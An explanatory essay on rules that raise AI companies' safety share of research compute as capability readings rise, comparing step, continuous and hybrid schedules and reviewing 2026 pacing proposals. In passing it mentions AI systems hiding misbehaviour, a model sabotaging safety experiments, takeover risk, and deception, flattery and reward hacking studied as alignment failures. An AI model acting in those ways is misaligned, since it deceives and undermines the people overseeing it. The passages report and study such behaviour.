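# Continuous schedules and threshold triggers for raising the safety share of automated AI research

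## What a safety share is and why it might follow a signal

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now hand much of their research to AI systems, which write the code, run the experiments and sometimes choose what to try next. Each company has to decide how much of this work goes to making AI more capable and how much to making it safe. The *safety share* is the fraction of a company's AI research compute (processor time), or of its automated research labor, that goes to safety and alignment work. Alignment work is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A company can keep the safety share fixed, or it can adopt a rule that raises the share as measurements show dangerous capabilities getting closer. Such a rule can raise the share gradually, or hold it steady until a measurement crosses a threshold and then raise it in one jump.

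### Automated AI research

AI research is a cycle of generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines automation as the use of AI for any part of that cycle, from a chatbot that suggests hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers that does all of it. Its definition of AI research and development (R&D) includes work on safety and security as well as capabilities.

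Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February, according to figures that Anthropic released in September and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 covered in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Leading" means roughly that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Nothing that Anthropic measured had reached the next level up, where no human steps in at all. Claude models both studied the tasks and graded how automated they were, so the 26% is partly an AI's estimate of its own role.

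Some safety research can also be automated. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Still, a company can now buy at least some safety research with compute, much as it buys capability research, so it can choose how to divide its compute between the two.

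The underlying worry is that research which speeds itself up could outpace the people in charge of it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by the think tank IFP's count, signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter offered little specific justification. IFP reviewed its claims and found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but much less certainty about how far that would speed up capabilities or what harm would follow. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) uses *pacing* to mean intervening to delay the date at which AI of a given capability arrives. One way to pace is to move compute from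 capability research to safety research, which slows capability work and adds to safety work.

### What to divide by

A company can use its chips for capability research, safety research or serving customers, and time spent on one use is unavailable for the others. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. One percentage point of that spending is close to $100 million a quarter.

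A safety share can be measured against all of a company's compute or only its research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example in which capability research takes 64% of a company's compute, other research (mainly safety) 4%, customers 19% and classifiers that watch for misuse 4%. Another 7% sits idle, and the last 2% is customer traffic that also feeds training. Safety research therefore gets 4% of all compute, or about 6% of research compute (4 out of 68).

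Larsen and Dean also give a second allocation, for a company that has slowed down. Capability research falls to 19%, safety research and classifiers rise to 11% each, and customers get 51%. The percentages below come from dividing figures in their two examples.

| How to count | Ordinary company | Slowed company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 4% | 11% |
| Safety research as a share of research compute | 6% | 37% |
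| Safety research plus misuse classifiers, as a share of all compute | 8% | 22% |

Safety research has not quite tripled, but its share of research compute has gone up about sixfold because total research compute shrank. A company could nearly double its safety share without doing any more safety work. If it halved capability research from 64 to 32, the unchanged 4 for safety would become 11% of the total. That may well be worth having, since slower capability progress leaves more time, but it doesn't add any safety research. If the base is all compute instead, a company that buys chips to serve many new customers will see its safety share fall even if nothing in its laboratories has changed. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% used yet another base, the compute the company had secured by that date.

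Labor is harder still to compare. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes up a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

where the labor may be human or AI. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. If safety research followed the same formula, doubling its compute alone would raise its output by about 37%, and only doubling both inputs would double it. The right exponents for safety are anybody's guess. Anthropic's view is that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training does, which would put more of the weight on labor. As AI takes over more of the labor the two bases should draw together, because the labor then runs on the same chips.

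### The best current figures

Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. The estimate was part of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covered how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. One reason to measure compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

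News reports disagree about what a companion figure of roughly 12% measures. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, the part of research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all research compute. IT之家's report is more detailed, and its reading is probably right. If so, safety's share of compute was about twice as large in Anthropic's automated research as in its research overall, and 12% is the better starting point for a rule about automated work.

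Both numbers are probably too low, because Anthropic left out work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers. Anyone measuring a safety share has to decide how to count work that does both. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify every project correctly. They recommend erring toward the capabilities label when a company's compute is restricted, because labeling a safety project as capabilities does less damage to pacing than labeling a capabilities project as safety. Anthropic's method errs in the same direction. A single week is also a small sample, since one large training run could lower the safety share for as long as it lasted.

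A fair comparison between companies would require a common method and independent checking. Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute and (except at Anthropic) staff, but does not separate safety from capabilities. Anthropic describes its own measures as prototypes.

### Why tie the share to a signal

Raising the safety share immediately takes compute away from capability research or from customers. If Larsen and Dean's ordinary company moved 4 points of compute from capability research to safety, capability research would lose about 6% of its compute. By Greenblatt's formula, with labor held fixed, capability progress would slow by about 3%, which is a small loss. Giving safety half of all research compute would slow it by about 25%, which is a lot to concede to a competitor that has not done the same. If the 4 points came from the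 compute that serves customers instead, they would lose a fifth of it and notice the difference.

The benefit of safety research to the company depends on how near the danger is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive, cheat or act in the world well enough for anyone to learn much about those failures. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are rich material for research, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The supervision experiment gives this some support, since a method that worked on small models did not carry over cleanly to large ones. This is a reason to do more of the work late, when the systems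 under study resemble the dangerous ones. The case for waiting is limited, though, because safety research also takes time to build up, and a company that waits until the danger is plain may have no time left.

Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems hide their misbehavior. If so, safety will fall behind at a company that automates both kinds of research and keeps the split constant, which is another reason to expect the right share to rise.

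A company could set its safety share without following a signal. It could hold the share constant, similar to what Lifland calls unconditional pacing, where one fixed limit applies throughout. It could raise the share by a set amount every January. Or its leaders could adjust the share as they see fit, with no rule written in advance.

A constant share is simple, but it has to be either too large in the early years or too small in the later ones. A calendar of increases is only as good as the forecast behind it. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with unusual access to Anthropic, studied the company's recent progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as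 fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On that estimate, a calendar drawn up in October 2025 using the old rate would have been about a year's worth of progress behind twelve months later. The estimate is shaky, and outsiders can't fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The calendar's dates would be wrong whatever caused the speed-up, which is also in dispute. METR attributes 80% of it to AI, while Tadepalli, after allowing for the growth in research compute, attributes less than half.

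### Indicator, reading and danger level

Anthropic's safety policy contains a measurement that could drive a rule of this sort, though the policy does not use it to set a safety share. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's threshold as capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause.

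The company would begin with an *indicator*, a measured quantity that may show how near danger is. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Another is pretraining loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. If the company uses the ECI, it compares the score's recent rate of increase with its former rate and gets a multiple, say 2. That multiple is the *reading*, the number the rule takes as its input. A more elaborate rule might blend several indicators into one reading. Finally, the company judges that its full safety effort has to be in place by the time progress runs at four times the old rate, which makes 4 the *danger level*. The 4 is made up, and nobody has measured the real danger level.

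Suppose the safety share is 6% at a reading of 1 and full effort is 30%. A gradual rule could add 8 percentage points for each unit increase in the reading, giving 14% at a reading of 2 and 30% at 4. A one-step rule could keep the share at 6% until the reading reaches 2, then raise it to 30%.

Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the gradual rule calls for a safety share of anything from about 8% to 22%, while the step rule calls for either 6% or 30%, depending on which side of 2 the true reading lies. People already disagree about that. Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, while Cotra, going by METR's report, thinks the company has already crossed it. If the true reading is close to 2, that disagreement changes the safety share by a point or two of research compute under the gradual rule and by 24 points under the step rule.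 But the step rule also reaches the full 30% at a reading of 2, well short of the danger level, while the gradual rule reaches it only at 4. The choice between the rules depends on how much each of those differences matters.

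## Step rules and continuous rules, and when each is the better choice

A rule for the safety share turns a reading, R, into a required share, s(R). Each rule here has a floor, L, which applies while danger looks far off, and a ceiling, H, which is the full safety effort. The rules differ in how the share moves from L to H as R rises.

In an invented example, a company tracks capability with an index that stands at 150 in month 0 and grows 5 points a month. The index reaches the danger level of 200 in month 10, and by then the safety share has to rise from 5% to 25%. Each monthly reading has an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of readings fall within 5 points of the true value. The company's *absorption rate*, the fastest its safety share can grow while the added work stays useful, is 2.5 percentage points a month. Its step rule triggers at an index of 160,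 and its linear rule raises the safety share from 5% at 160 to 25% at 200.

### The formulas

A *step rule* has one threshold, T:

s(R) = L if R < T, and s(R) = H if R ≥ T.

With T at 160, the company keeps its share at 5% for two months and then has to raise it to 25% at once.

A *multi-step rule* divides the same rise among n thresholds. If the steps are equal,

s(R) = L + (H − L) × k/n,

where k is the number of thresholds the reading has reached. Four steps at 160, 170, 180 and 190 would add 5 percentage points each.

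A *linear rule with a floor and a ceiling* raises the share in proportion to the reading's progress from a starting point, A, to an end point, B:

s(R) = L + (H − L) × (R − A)/(B − A) for readings between A and B,

with L below that range and H above it. In the example each index point adds half a percentage point. The index grows 5 points a month, so the required share grows 2.5 percentage points a month.

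An *S-shaped rule* rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

s(R) = L + (H − L)/(1 + e^(−g(R − M))),

where M is the reading at the middle of the rise and g sets the steepness. The last column of the table uses M = 180 and g = 0.2. All the figures assume error-free readings, and they show what each rule requires, which may be more than the company can absorb by that date.

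| Month | Index | One step | Four steps | Linear | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 160 | 25% | 10% | 5% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 170 | 25% | 15% | 10% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 180 | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15.0% |
| 8 | 190 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 200 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 24.6% |

The logistic curve never quite reaches its ceiling, so a company that needs the full 25% at 200 would have to set H a little higher and cap the result.

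The more steps a multi-step rule has, the closer it is to the linear rule. The largest gap between them occurs just as the reading crosses a threshold and equals one step, which is 5 percentage points with four steps and half a point with forty. A company that measures its compute split to the nearest point couldn't distinguish the forty-step rule from the linear one.

The linear rule can also behave like a step if the company squeezes the whole rise into the range from 159 to 161. The rule is still continuous, because a small enough change in the reading always makes a small change in the share. But each index point now moves the share by 10 percentage points, and an ordinary measurement error can carry the reading across the entire range. The S-shaped rule also becomes more like a step as g grows. The middle 80% of its rise takes up 4.4/g index points, which is 22 points when g is 0.2 and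 2.2 when g is 2. How a rule behaves therefore depends more on the width of the range over which the share rises, compared with the measurement error and with how far the index moves between readings, than on whether the rule is continuous.

### Dead bands, ratchets and hybrids

These formulas use only the latest reading. When the index is close to 160, errors will push the readings back and forth across the threshold, and under a plain step rule the company would raise and cut its safety share by 20 percentage points from month to month. Lifland notes that under conditional pacing a company might be slowing down one week and not the next.

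A *dead band* prevents this by switching the higher share off at a lower reading than the one that switches it on. The company might go to 25% when the reading reaches 160 and return to 5% only when it falls to 150. In between, the share stays where it was. A household thermostat works the same way, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every minute. With a dead band, the reading alone no longer determines the share. At 155 the share could be 5% or 25%, depending on which threshold the index reached last. The company also reacts late to a real decline.

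Gradual rules can have dead bands too. The company could apply the linear formula every month but change its share only when the result is more than 3 percentage points from the current share. The share would then rise in small jumps rather than smoothly, but the company would change its plans less often.

A *ratchet* never lowers the share. Each month the company takes the larger of last month's share and the share that the formula gives for the new reading. This makes sense if the index measures the best model the company has built, since the company still has that model next month. A falling reading must come from measurement error or a change in the benchmarks. But a ratchet also makes upward errors permanent. Under the linear rule, this is a mild problem while the index keeps growing. If the reading is 170 when the truth is 160, the share is set at 10% instead of 5%, and the true index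 reaches 170 two months later. Under the step rule, one mistaken reading above the threshold commits the company to the full 25% permanently.

Whether a ratchet is wise in the long run depends on whether the need for safety work ever falls. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on how the need for safety investment changes as a technology becomes more powerful, distinguishes "once-and-done" problems from ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and applying them now costs next to nothing. Computer security keeps needing work because each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Many technologies have some of both, and the essay's typical curve rises to a peak and then settles at a lower long-run level. (Its "safety tax" is safety investment divided by capability investment, so a safety share of 25% is a tax of 33%.)

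If AI follows that curve, a ratchet will keep the share at its highest level long after the peak has passed. But the essay also allows for several peaks, as the technology passes through different regimes, and a company that cut its safety work after one peak could be unprepared for the next. Keeping the share too high for a while seems the less harmful mistake, if the danger is as serious as these rules presuppose. A company could limit the waste by letting the ratchet lapse on a fixed date unless an outside reviewer renews it.

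Some economic theory favors limits that can both tighten and loosen. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator who doesn't know what else a developer may learn about a risky technology. The best policy in that model combines a fixed tax with a hard quota on development that changes with the regulator's beliefs. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that people learn about a technology's dangers by waiting as well as by developing it. It shows that an adjustable speed limit works whatever the firm's preferences and way of learning, and that it is the only such policy the regulator would still want to keep later. Both models concern how far or how fast a technology advances, not the safety share of research, but they are useful here because they show that a limit can be strict at any given time and still change only as fast as the evidence does.

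A *hybrid* adds a hard trigger to a gradual rule. In the example, the company could follow the linear rule up to 190 and then go straight to 25%. The jump would be 5 percentage points instead of 20, and the full effort would be due two months before the danger level. The trigger can also be an event that the index doesn't measure, such as the discovery that a model has been sabotaging safety experiments. Lifland argues that even proposals that require safeguards but don't directly limit compute need a hard restriction that applies when the safeguards are missing. One example is a pause on all training runs above a certain size until the company has put the safeguards in place.

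The jump can also come before the gradual increase. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of compute to safety by the time the Epoch Capabilities Index reaches 205, and raise the share progressively after that.

### The best share when the probability of danger is known

To see which shape is best in principle, suppose for now that measurement error is not a problem. The company knows the probability, p, that danger is near enough for its safety work to matter. It chooses a share s to maximize

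p·V(s) − c·s,

where V(s) is what the safety work is worth if the danger is real, and c is the cost of giving all research compute to safety. The company should keep adding to the share until the last bit of safety work is worth just what it costs, which happens when p·V′(s) = c. The answer depends on how V grows.

Take diminishing returns first, with V(s) = v√s, so that quadrupling the share only doubles the benefit. The condition becomes pv/(2√s) = c, and the best share is

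s = (pv/2c)².

The best share rises smoothly with p. If giving all research compute to safety would be worth twice its cost when danger is certain (v = 2c), the formula reduces to s = p². The best share is then 9% at a probability of 30%, 16% at 40% and 25% at 50%. Revising the probability from 49% to 51% raises the share by only 2 percentage points.

A company in this position could still use a step rule. If it can choose only between 5% and 25%, it should switch when p reaches about 36%. The loss is largest at the switch, where the best share would be 13% and either available share gives up about 15% of the net benefit. Adding 13% as a middle level cuts the largest loss to about 6%. A step rule with a handful of levels therefore gets nearly all the net benefit of a continuous rule, as long as the thresholds are in the right places.

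With constant returns, V(s) = v·s, and the company's objective becomes (pv − c)·s. If pv is larger than c, each additional unit of safety work is worth more than it costs, and the company should raise the safety share to its ceiling. If pv is smaller, the share should stay at its floor. A step rule is therefore optimal, with the threshold at p = c/v. With v = 2c the threshold is 50%, so the safety share should be 5% when p is 49% and 25% when p is 51%. A mistake close to the threshold loses little, however, because at 51% the extra 20 percentage points are worth only 2% more than they cost.

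The jump also depends on each point of compute taken from capability research slowing that research by the same amount. Each further point probably slows it by more than the last, as Greenblatt's formula for software progress implies when labor is held fixed. If so, and if returns to safety are constant, a company's safety share rises steeply instead of jumping, from 5% at a probability of 50% to 25% at about 57%.

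So far the share has been a function of p, but the company's rule is based on a reading of the index. The two are linked by the company's belief about where the danger level lies. If the company were certain that danger begins at 200, p would be close to 0 until the reading came within the necessary lead time and close to 1 afterwards, so the best rule would be a step, whatever the returns. If the company thought the danger level equally likely to be anywhere from 160 to 200, the probability that the index had already passed it would rise in a straight line across that range. If it thought a level near 180 most likely, with levels further away less likely, that probability would follow an S-shaped curve. Part of the case for a gradual rule therefore comes from ignorance about where the danger lies, and a company that learned more about the danger level should make its rule steeper.

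Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works through a similar trade-off for a whole country, which divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. In the model, part of the risk can't be removed at any price, and each additional dollar removes a constant fraction of whatever removable risk is left. At the best level of spending,

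s/(1 − s) = (elasticity of risk to spending) × (size of the risk) × (value of life),

where the elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Numerically, the best spending is 8.3% of GDP for a risk of 0.5%, 15.8% for a risk of 1% and 23.2% for a risk of 2%.

These figures are about national income, so they are a poor guide to the right share for a company's research, but the shape of the response is more informative. When the risk is below a cutoff, about a quarter of one percent with Jones's baseline values, the best spending is zero. Above it, spending climbs steeply at first and then levels off. The square-root formula curves the other way and never gives zero, because it makes the first bit of safety work almost infinitely productive. In Jones's model even the first dollar does only a limited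 amount of good, so a small enough risk isn't worth any spending. Diminishing returns make the response continuous in both models but not linear, and near the cutoff a continuous response can be steep enough to look like a step.

### Switching costs and minimum program sizes

Changing the share can cause losses, because researchers have to drop projects and learn new ones, and experiments stop halfway. Suppose each change causes a fixed loss, F, however large the change. The company should then change the share only if the gain exceeds F.

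With square-root returns, the loss from staying at a share s₀ when the best share is s* is c(√s* − √s₀)². In the example with v = 2c, √s* equals p, so the company should change its share only when p differs from √s₀ by more than √(F/c). Suppose F is 1% of c, which is as much as the company would lose by giving up 1% of its research compute for the period. A company at 5% would wait until p reached about 32%, then go straight to 10.5%. It wouldn't return to 5% unless p fell to about 22%. F is therefore enough to justify a dead band, even without measurement error.

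The band is wide for such a small cost, and cutting F to a quarter only halves it. This is because a share slightly off the best one loses very little, so small corrections aren't worth making. For a company that looks further ahead, the band narrows if it expects to keep the new share for a long time, because the one-time cost matters less. If it expects p to keep rising, it should make fewer, larger jumps so that it doesn't incur F again soon.

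With constant returns, the same cost replaces the single threshold with two. The company would raise the safety share to 25% when p rose above 52.5% and cut it back to 5% when p fell below 47.5%.

If safety work must reach a minimum size to be useful, the best schedule includes a jump, even when returns diminish and changing the share carries no penalty. Suppose that safety work achieves nothing until it gets 10% of research compute, and follows the square-root formula from there. A company with no safety program should wait until p reaches about 16%, when a 10% program first becomes worthwhile. It should then start the program at 10%, hold it there until p reaches about 32%, and raise the share smoothly afterwards. The result is a step followed by a gradual rise, the same order as in ptd's proposal. But a company whose program is already above the minimum size has no reason to jump on this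 account, unless it wants to begin a new kind of safety work that has a large minimum of its own.

### Which case safety research resembles

No one has measured how the value of safety research grows with the safety share, and the formal models rely on assumptions about it. Jones and Gan (2026) both assume diminishing returns. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, doubling safety's share of all compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

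*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an analogous result from computer security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protecting against that loss, and often much less, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. This limit rises in proportion to the expected loss, which fits a gradual rule. It is doubtful how well the result carries over to AI, though, because it applies to losses that a firm can price, and loss of control over AI may not be one of them.

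*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* makes the stronger claim that a company running AI systems might get much or most of the available safety benefit by reserving expensive, specialized agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If the benefits of safety research were similarly concentrated, the first few percentage points of safety share would provide most of them. But research is harder to target, because people often can't tell in advance which project will matter.

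More direct evidence comes from experiments with automated safety research, and some of it points toward constant returns. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes an Anthropic experiment on weak supervisors and strong models that used nine agents in parallel. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. If output grew in proportion to the number of agents, doubling a company's spending would double its safety progress, and the best rule would be close to a step.

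Their own results give reason for doubt. They compared nine agents that each started from a different research direction with nine that had no assigned direction. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own answers, and they improved more slowly and finished with lower scores. Agents added to a group like that would mostly repeat each other's work. Assigning directions prevented this, but someone has to come up with them, and a thousand agents would need a great many. Because both groups had nine agents, the experiment is only indirect evidence and doesn't measure how output grows with the number of agents.

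In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a follow-up that covers more problems, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five agents to work on ten known failures of AI models, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it on a small model, looked at the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving. The agents closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task) after trying 44 methods, but only 26% of the gap on flattery after trying 221.

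Returns differ a great deal between problems, and on any one problem they must eventually run out because a score can't go above perfect. But a company with a long list of equally valuable problems could still get nearly constant returns on its safety research as a whole by starting new problems until it reached the end of the list.

There seem to be few measurable problems relative to the money available. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960. Training adds computing time, roughly 110 hours on a single chip for the longest run at half an hour per method. One percentage point of Anthropic's compute spending, close to $100 million a quarter, would pay for tens of thousands of such runs, but there aren't tens of thousands of well-understood alignment failures with good benchmarks. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running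 experiments to designing the tests that score them. Steeply diminishing returns are thus the better assumption for the safety research that AI can already do well, and they favor a gradual rule. Better ways of creating new tests would weaken that conclusion.

At these costs, the minimum useful program for problems of this kind is probably tiny. A company could start work on another failure for a few thousand dollars, so it doesn't need to wait and then increase spending all at once. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though the largest of these was still small by current standards. In an early test on a frontier model, Chen and colleagues had an agent train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's scores on the ten failures came close to those of the released model.

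Other safety work may have a much larger minimum. The method that Wen and colleagues could not carry over to a production model gained half a point there, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect their adaptation more than the method itself, but finding out that it didn't carry over required a production-scale experiment, and a company can't run only a fraction of one. Research on how to supervise AI on tasks that people can't reliably judge is also outside what Chen and colleagues tested, because no benchmark can show whether it worked. If that research needs a dedicated group with its own large experiments, a company has reason to fund it in one step, even while the rest of its safety share rises gradually.

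There is little evidence on switching costs. In a securities filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its chips one "fungible pool", which it can use to serve customers, to do its own internal work, or to study and build models. That suggests a low cost of moving chips from capability research to safety research. Anthropic also warns in the filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure could become poorly suited to its needs if they change. That risk matters more when compute moves between training and serving customers than when it moves between two kinds of research, which often run similar experiments.

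Researchers are harder to reassign than compute. A researcher who changes fields every month will not get much done, and a safety team that expects cuts next quarter will have trouble hiring. A company could therefore adjust compute every month, with a narrow dead band, and change the size of its human teams in larger steps, with a wider band or a ratchet. As AI takes over more of the research labor, the difficulty of reassigning people should matter less, and the company could narrow the bands.

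## The rules proposed for AI companies so far

Most rules proposed for AI companies regulate the pace of capability research and let each company decide its safety share. Two proposals from 2026, one from a forecasting group and one from an individual on an internet forum, set a minimum for safety work. Both would change that minimum as capabilities grow, but neither they nor the proposals about pace appear to include a continuous formula.

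### Conditional and unconditional pacing

Lifland classifies pacing proposals by whether they depend on a signal. *Unconditional* pacing applies the same limit whatever anyone measures, such as a 10% cap on compute for AI R&D throughout the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far exceeding human abilities. *Conditional* pacing applies a limit only when some condition holds, such as a bad risk assessment or a model crossing a capability threshold. Between the two is *quasi-conditional* pacing, in which the people in charge tighten or loosen the limit based on how things are going, without having written down the triggers in advance.

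The step and continuous rules in the previous section are all conditional. An unconditional rule sets the same limit whatever the reading is. A quasi-conditional rule can't be written as a formula, because nobody can work out the required limit from the reading alone.

A flat limit doesn't depend on measurements, so measurement errors can't trigger it and a company gains nothing by doing badly on a test. A conditional limit restricts companies less if the danger turns out to be far away, but it may bind one company and not its rival. Ad hoc adjustment can consider evidence that no index covers, but competitors can't predict it, and whoever makes the adjustments has to resist commercial pressure each time.

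### Minimum shares for safety work

In August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out four options for the US government. The second would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work. The paper gives both figures as examples.

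These numbers leave at most 5% of compute for capability research, so safety would get at least 83% of research compute. Larsen and Dean's ordinary company would have to cut its capability research by more than 90% and increase its safety research sixfold. By Greenblatt's formula, with labor held fixed, its software progress would slow to about a third of its former speed, or less if the company's AI researchers ran on the same chips.

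The government would also learn to measure frontier capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index and private benchmarks that companies can't train for, and would use the measurements to adjust the two minimums. Lifland and colleagues' outline doesn't specify how many points to add to the safety share for a given rise in the index, so the rule is so far what Lifland calls quasi-conditional.

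To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, auditors would check only that the company publishes the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research if its rivals can read it. But publication doesn't show that the work makes anything safer, and a company could fill its 25% with harmless projects of little value. That could easily happen if good problems are scarce, as they seem to be for the kinds of safety research that AI can already automate.

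ptd proposes the other minimum, a safety share of 25% by the time AI reaches an ECI of 205. ptd takes the figure from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The comparison is loose, because a nuclear operator spends that money on building a plant of known design, whereas an AI company would be researching problems it may not yet understand.

The 205 comes from comparing an AI attack with a nuclear accident. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl, caused about $700 billion of damage. ptd's candidate for the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, caused perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion, when the strongest public model had an ECI score of 169. An increase of 5 ECI points used to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take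 humans. ptd assumes that danger also doubles every 5 points. Going from 169 to 205 would then multiply the damage by about 147, to between $440 billion and $880 billion, which is similar to the damage from Chernobyl.

ptd calls this heavily simplified, and the answer is very sensitive to the doubling assumption. If danger doubled every 3 points, the same damage would be possible at an index of about 191. If it doubled every 10 points, the figure would be about 241.

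The trigger also comes late. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top human experts at about 210 on the index, so the full 25% might be due only one doubling before that. ptd admits that the demand looks like "a bad joke" next to plans that would hold capability research below 20% of compute. The argument for it is that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter commitments.

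The two proposals also differ in where the compute for safety work comes from. The AI Futures Project's proposal guarantees customers 70% of compute, so compute for extra safety work has to come almost entirely from capability research. ptd's 25% could come from customers instead, and Gan models the choice between those two sources.

### Caps and thresholds for capability research

Larsen and Dean propose an unconditional cap on the share of compute a company may use for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement. Even the slowed company in their example, which uses 19% of its compute for capability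 research, would exceed this cap.

They propose limiting compute because any real slowdown has to reduce an input to AI development or make the company use its inputs less efficiently, and auditors can count compute. Lifland adds a reason to restrict research as well as large training runs. If companies could keep improving their algorithms while waiting for permission to train, they would accumulate a "software overhang" of unused progress. Capabilities might then jump as soon as permission came, and a foreign competitor could steal the algorithms in the meantime.

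Greenblatt's formula implies that cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress if labor stayed the same, so a year of progress would take about two years. This slowdown would match the estimated delay if the explosion were otherwise about a year away, though the formula covers only software.

The cap only partly determines the safety share. The ordinary company would free up 49 points of compute. If it gave them all to customers, safety would rise from 6% to 21% of research compute without any additional safety research. Giving them all to safety would raise the share to 78%. Westover and Sheffield would keep narrow safety work out of the restricted category so that companies can use their remaining compute for it, but would not require them to do so.

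The Institute for Progress (IFP) prefers a conditional rule. The first stage is to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from that research to either safety or *diffusion*. Safety includes work that makes society more resilient to AI, and diffusion means the wider use of existing AI through inference and new applications. A company that moved all those resources to diffusion would comply without doing any more safety research.

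IFP wants thresholds mostly for political reasons. Some people doubt that AI research can ever be automated enough to speed up progress much, while others expect this soon, but both groups could agree today on what to do if it happens. IFP also wants to avoid slowing a beneficial technology over a risk that may not materialize, and it expects that even paced automated research could bring much faster progress than today's. IFP has proposed a step rule but has not yet specified the threshold or the size of the step.

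The first of the AI Futures Project's four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Taken literally, this requirement would also stop any safety research that needs compute during the pause. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away.

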